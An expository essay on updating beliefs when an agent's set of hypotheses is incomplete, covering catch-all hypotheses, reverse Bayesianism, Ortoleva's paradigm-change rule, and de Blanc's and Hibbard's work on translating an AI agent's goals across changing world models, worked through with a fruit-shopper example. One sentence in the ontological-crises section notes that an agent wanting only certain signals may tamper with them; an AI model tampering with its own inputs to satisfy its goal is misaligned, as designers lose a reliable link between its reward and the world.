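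Suppose she gets a free taste every day from fruit that is always equally ripe, and enjoys 60 per cent of the tastes, at random. Her hypotheses predict 90, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that when the truth is missing, the posterior usually settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the true frequencies. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a hypothesis that predicts a pleasant taste with probability p, it is

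0.6 · log(0.6/p) + 0.4 · log(0.4/(1 − p))

which (in natural logarithms) is 0.31 for 0.9, 0.19 for 0.3, 0.38 for 0.2 and 0.75 for 0.1. The closest hypothesis is therefore "unripe, likes", which predicts 0.3. The prediction of 0.9 is no further from 0.6 in ordinary terms, but it makes the frequent unpleasant tastes very improbable. From equal priors, after 100 tastes of which 60 are pleasant, the odds for "unripe, likes" over "ripe, likes" are about 150,000 to 1. The shopper is almost certain that she likes bananas and that these ones are unripe.

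She can't see the problem in her posteriors, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another and the posteriors still add up to 1. To notice it, she would have to compare her favourite hypothesis with the data directly. That hypothesis predicts about 30 pleasant tastes in 100, and 60 is more than six standard deviations too many. The posterior also doesn't always settle. If two hypotheses predict 25 and 75 per cent and the truth is 50, the odds between them can swing back and forth forever.

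Complete sets of hypotheses are rare outside textbooks. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who could estimate the chances of reaching India, turning back or drowning, but not of finding a continent he had never heard of.

Overlooking some propositions does no harm if they are independent of the ones the agent considers. Grant and Quiggin (2005), in *Consistent Bayesian updating with unconsidered propositions*, treat an agent's prior as one part of a probability function over a complete set of states that she cannot survey. An observer who could survey it would update the whole function and then derive the probabilities of the propositions she considers. The agent updates only her own part. Grant and Quiggin prove that her probabilities always agree with the observer's if and only if this independence holds.

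Suppose the shopper never looks at discount stickers. She loses nothing if the shop puts them on at random. But if the shop puts them on old fruit, so that a banana is overripe with probability 0.7 when it has a sticker and 0.2 when it doesn't, her probability will differ from that of someone who looks. Whether the stickers are independent of ripeness explains the difference, but she can't easily test for independence because she would first have to think of the stickers.

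### "None of the above"

She can always complete her list by adding "none of the above". Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis, a term from Abner Shimony. But to update it on a pleasant taste E, she needs a likelihood. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the hypotheses she has left out, and C is the catch-all, this is

P(E | C) = P(K₁ | C) · P(E | K₁) + P(K₂ | C) · P(E | K₂) + …

and she can't calculate the sum without knowing what the hypotheses are. Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior of 0.1 and each of her four hypotheses 0.225. After a pleasant taste, the posterior of the catch-all is 0 if its likelihood is 0, and 0.23 if its likelihood is 1. Her evidence does not say where in that range it should be. The odds among the four listed hypotheses are the same throughout.

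The prior of the catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", is also hard to justify. According to de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, most writers on the subject think the catch-all is defective for this reason, and they amend Bayesian theory to do without it. Shimony confined probabilities to the hypotheses under consideration in a particular investigation. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn keep the catch-all but give it an indefinite probability or none at all. De Canson defends the orthodox theory, arguing that someone who thinks of a new possibility has learned to draw a finer distinction within a space of possibilities that was already complete. For example, "it is a plantain" was part of "none of the above" before the person thought of it.

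Subjective Bayesians should find it fairly easy to accept a prior for the catch-all hypothesis, because they don't demand a principled basis for any other prior. Its likelihood seems to me a harder problem for an agent who wants to learn, because she has to judge how well theories that nobody has described would predict her evidence.

### Making room for a newcomer

Suppose the shopper has no catch-all hypothesis. As in the earlier example, one pleasant taste has moved her from equal priors to probabilities of 0.600, 0.200, 0.133 and 0.067. A friend now tells her that the fruit might be a plantain. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, she keeps the ratios between the old probabilities, so if she gives the plantain 0.10, she multiplies each old probability by 0.9.

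She could also reset all five hypotheses to 0.20, or go back to equal priors over the five and update on the taste again. The last method needs a likelihood for the new hypothesis, so suppose a plantain would taste pleasant with probability 0.6. Suppose also that a plantain has a utility of 3 for her.

| Hypothesis | Old ratios, newcomer at 0.10 | Reset | Equal priors, then the taste |
|---|---|---|---|
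| Ripe banana, likes | 0.540 | 0.200 | 0.429 |
| Unripe banana, likes | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| Ripe banana, dislikes | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.095 |
| Unripe banana, dislikes | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| Plantain | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
| Expected utility of the fruit | 6.66 | 3.80 | 5.90 |

An apple is worth 5, so the shopper who resets switches to the apple. She discards the evidence from the taste about bananas, although her friend said nothing to discredit it. Going back and updating again keeps the old ratios and gives the new hypothesis a probability of 0.286. She then has the beliefs she would have had if she had thought of plantains from the start. But this result depends on a prior of 1/5, which would have been different if she had divided the possibilities differently.

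Karni and Vierø derive their rule from preferences. In their theory, a state specifies what every available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence that either act might have, there are nine. If she discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. Their main axiom for new consequences requires that if two acts differ only in the old states, the agent's preference between them stays as it was before the discovery. That preference depended on the ratios between the old probabilities, so those ratios must stay the same too. The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If the shopper conditions her new probabilities on "it is a banana", 0.54 becomes 0.54/0.9 = 0.6 again.

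The rule doesn't determine the 0.10. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that Savage's theory doesn't determine priors either. In both theories, an observer can infer the missing probability from the agent's choices. The comparison is fair, but this doesn't help the shopper, who needs the probability in order to choose.

The rule determines more if the results of different acts are independent, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) assume in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. Suppose the shopper was certain that apples never give her a rash and thought that bananas would with probability 0.2. She then learns that apples cause one with probability 0.1. The probability of no rash is now 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, of a rash from bananas alone 0.18, from apples alone 0.08, and from both 0.02. But she has to know the 0.1 before she can calculate these, and independence fails if a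 single allergy would cause both rashes.

An agent whose set included a catch-all can take a new hypothesis's probability from it. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) describes an agent who draws balls from an urn and gives red 1/2, blue 1/4 and "some new colour" 1/4. When she discovers green, she divides the last quarter, giving 1/16 to green and 3/16 to the colours still unseen. Red and blue keep their probabilities, not just the ratio between them. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) uses the ratio condition for this kind of sampling, where the agent may expect something new without being able to describe it.

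### When the old ratios should change

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of these two original hypotheses has changed.

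Suppose an affair and a warm friendship seemed equally likely beforehand, and a secret visit has probability 0.5 if they are having an affair and 0.05 if they are warm friends. The visit makes the odds 10 to 1 for an affair. Once you think of the party, a secret visit by a warm friend seems less strange. Its probability rises to perhaps 0.2, and the odds of an affair fall to 2.5 to 1.

A new distinction can have the same effect without adding a rival hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who wonders whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she now considers a thriller more likely relative to a comedy.

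Defenders of the rule can divide such cases into two steps, in which you first become aware of the party with the old ratios intact and then learn something that changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a more general rule that combines growing awareness with ordinary conditioning. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which there is nothing to condition on. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but in his the agent revises what she is aware of and then extends her beliefs to cover it. Steele and Stefánsson object that a separate learning step is artificial, because nothing happens in it that you could learn from.

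The objection is persuasive for the party, where the suggestion changed how well friendship explained the visit. The plantain is different because it is a rival to all four banana hypotheses and doesn't change how likely each of them made a pleasant taste. If she had included it from the start, Bayes' rule would have given the same ratios. So she should keep the old ratios unless the new hypothesis changes the old likelihoods, in which case she should recalculate them. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in restricted settings of this kind. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out old possibilities.

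### News with a probability of zero

An agent may have thought of a hypothesis and dismissed it. Karni and Vierø mention the French doctors who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water during the attempt to build the Panama Canal. The water kept ants out of the beds, but the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in it. If a doctor had given zero probability to the hypothesis that mosquitoes carry yellow fever, conditioning could never have raised it. Karni and Vierø's rule lets him give the hypothesis a positive probability by scaling down the probabilities of everything he had thought possible by the same factor, but again does not determine that factor.

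*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) gives a rule for updating on news to which the agent assigned a probability of zero or nearly zero. The agent has several theories, each with its own probabilities for events, and a weight for each theory. She acts on the theory with the highest weight and ignores the others. If the probability of the news under that theory is above a threshold ε, she updates the theory by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, she multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of the news under that theory, adopts the theory that now has the highest weight, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

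Suppose the shopper gives weight 0.9 to "the shop sells bananas" and 0.1 to "the shop sells plantains". Her fruit is still hard and green after two weeks, which has probability 0.01 under the banana theory and 0.5 under the plantain theory. If ε is 0.05, she drops the banana theory and compares 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. She adopts the plantain theory and acts as if it were certain, whereas a Bayesian who averaged over both theories would give it 0.05/0.059, or about 0.85. If ε is 0, she keeps the banana theory. If the news had probability zero under the banana theory, Bayes' rule would have given 0/0, but Ortoleva's rule would still lead her to adopt the plantain theory.

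Ortoleva wanted a model of how people behave, since they tend to overreact to dramatic news. As advice, the rule is flawed because, like any method that acts on the single most probable theory, it ignores the others until something goes wrong. It also needs a theory to fall back on. Ortoleva assumes that for any possible news, at least one of the agent's theories gives it a positive probability, so the right hypothesis may be unused but can't be missing from the set. Schipper distinguishes giving a hypothesis zero probability from being unaware of it. Someone who gives plantains a probability of zero would happily bet everything she owns that a fruit is not a plantain, while someone who has never heard of plantains has no opinion about the bet.

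Schipper combines Ortoleva's rule with reverse Bayesianism because he doubts that an agent should trust her old ratios once the set behind them has proved defective. In his example, she gives a weight of 1 − 1/n to a prior with even odds on some proposition and 1/n to a prior with odds of 2 to 1. If n is 10, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. When she becomes aware of a further distinction, she can extend each prior in many ways. She divides the 0.9 equally among ten extensions of the even-odds prior, at 0.09 each, and puts the whole 0.1 on one extension of the 2-to-1 prior. The heaviest prior now has odds of 2 to 1, so she appears to have abandoned her old ratio.

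This is better evidence against picking the prior with the most weight than against keeping the old ratios. If she averaged the priors instead, the proposition would have a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after.

### A goal that no longer fits the world

So far the shopper has known what each outcome was worth once someone described it to her. She could lose that knowledge if her model of the world changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment, including the states it thinks possible. An agent with a classical model of physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

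One could avoid the problem by defining the goal over what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world itself, and an agent that wants only certain signals may tamper with them. He proposes translating the goal instead.

Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function on the states of O₀. The translation is a map φ that gives each new state s a probability distribution over the old states t. The new utility of s is then the average

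φ(t₁|s) · U(t₁) + … + φ(tₙ|s) · U(tₙ)

De Blanc tests this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it finds out that the corridor has five places.

A good map should let the agent predict with one model by using the other. To predict the result of a step in the new model, for example, it can translate its place into the old model, take the step there, and translate back. For the way back it needs a second map, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. For each action x, let Tˣ be the matrix of probabilities for moving between states, and let A be the matrix of probabilities for what the agent sees in each state. De Blanc chooses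 both maps together to minimise

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sums run over actions and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the columns. (His printed formula has an extra map in each of the terms for A, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows his description in words.)

His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

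| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc considers it barely plausible that the agent should instead stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The criterion rules this out because, if φ sent new place 4 to old place 4, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end at that place. The agent actually sees neither end there, so the divergence would be infinite.

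The translation is much rougher in the middle. Suppose the agent steps right from new place 3 and predicts the result through the old model. With de Blanc's maps, it assigns probability 0.50 to ending up in place 5 and 0.36 to place 4, although the step always leads to place 4. This error doesn't matter for a goal at the end of the corridor, but it would for other goals. If the old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. An agent that valued every step to the right equally would now value the two middle steps half as much as the outer ones.

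De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and it is not feasible to compute for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models divide time differently, or if the world is continuous. He also wonders whether to drop the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about the state within a model. Designers could then write a single model, assign utilities to some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

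The criterion also matches only predictions, and two things can have the same predictions but different values. Suppose the shopper translates "plantain" into her banana hypotheses by matching only its 0.6 chance of a pleasant taste. An even mixture of "ripe, likes" and "unripe, likes" predicts 0.6 and has a utility of 7. A mixture of 0.625 "ripe, likes" and 0.375 "unripe, dislikes" also predicts 0.6 but has a utility of 6.25. If a plantain is worth 3 to her, both utilities are wrong. More observations would narrow the choice of mixtures, but they would improve the utility estimate only if what she observes reflects what she values.

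Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, takes a different approach to agents that must learn their model of the world. The designers write specifications, such as a person's name, address, description and photographs, instead of defining the goal over the states of an early model. The agent then looks for whatever matches them in the model it has learned, so it could replace that model without translating its goal from the old one. Hibbard accepts that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. They may also match more than intended. "A long, curved fruit with a thick skin" fits both bananas and plantains, and a shopper who described a banana this way would have to know why she wanted it to say which fruit counts.

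### Adding a missing objective

In Karni and Vierø's theorem on reverse Bayesianism, the new utility function agrees with the old one on every old outcome. Hearing of plantains gives the shopper something new to value but doesn't change how she compares apples with bananas. The theorem doesn't determine the plantain's utility. She has to find that by comparing the plantain with gambles over outcomes she already knows.

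That seems right for a new fruit. Schipper says an experiment he ran with Ma did not reject the assumption that people's attitudes to risk stay the same when they become aware of further outcomes. But the discoveries in the experiment were only extra lottery prizes. He thinks the rule suits ordinary discoveries better than transformative ones of the kind Paul describes.

A missing candidate objective is harder to add than a missing outcome. Suppose the shopper gives "enjoyment matters more" 0.6 and "health matters more" 0.4. She then reads about farm workers' wages and thinks fairness to the growers might matter most. If she gives this candidate 0.10, the old ones fall to 0.54 and 0.36, by the same arithmetic as before. But the new candidate also needs a utility for every old outcome, in units comparable with the others. Without these utilities, the 0.10 doesn't determine how much fairness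 influences her choice. She also can't set the 0.10 by reviewing her evidence, because a pleasant taste is as likely if fairness matters most as if enjoyment does.

She can still ask whether an objective she hasn't thought of could change today's choice. After the pleasant taste, the banana was worth 7.07 and the apple 5. Suppose she gives "none of the above" a probability of q and assumes that any unlisted objective values both fruits between 0 and 10. In the worst case, it would value the banana at 0 and the apple at 10. The banana is still the better choice if

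(1 − q) · 2.07 > 10q

which holds when q is below about 0.17. She therefore doesn't need an exact probability for the catch-all, or any likelihood for it, if she is confident that it is small. But the limit of 10 is a guess about an objective that nobody has described, and if an unlisted objective could make the difference between the fruits a hundred times as large, q would have to be below about 0.002.

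Karni and Vierø (2014) consider an agent who expects her awareness to grow, and derive from her choices a utility for outcomes she cannot yet describe. An observer could use it to tell whether she looks forward to the unknown or dreads it. But her attitude is not evidence about what she will find, and she may have to revise it as soon as someone describes the outcome to her.
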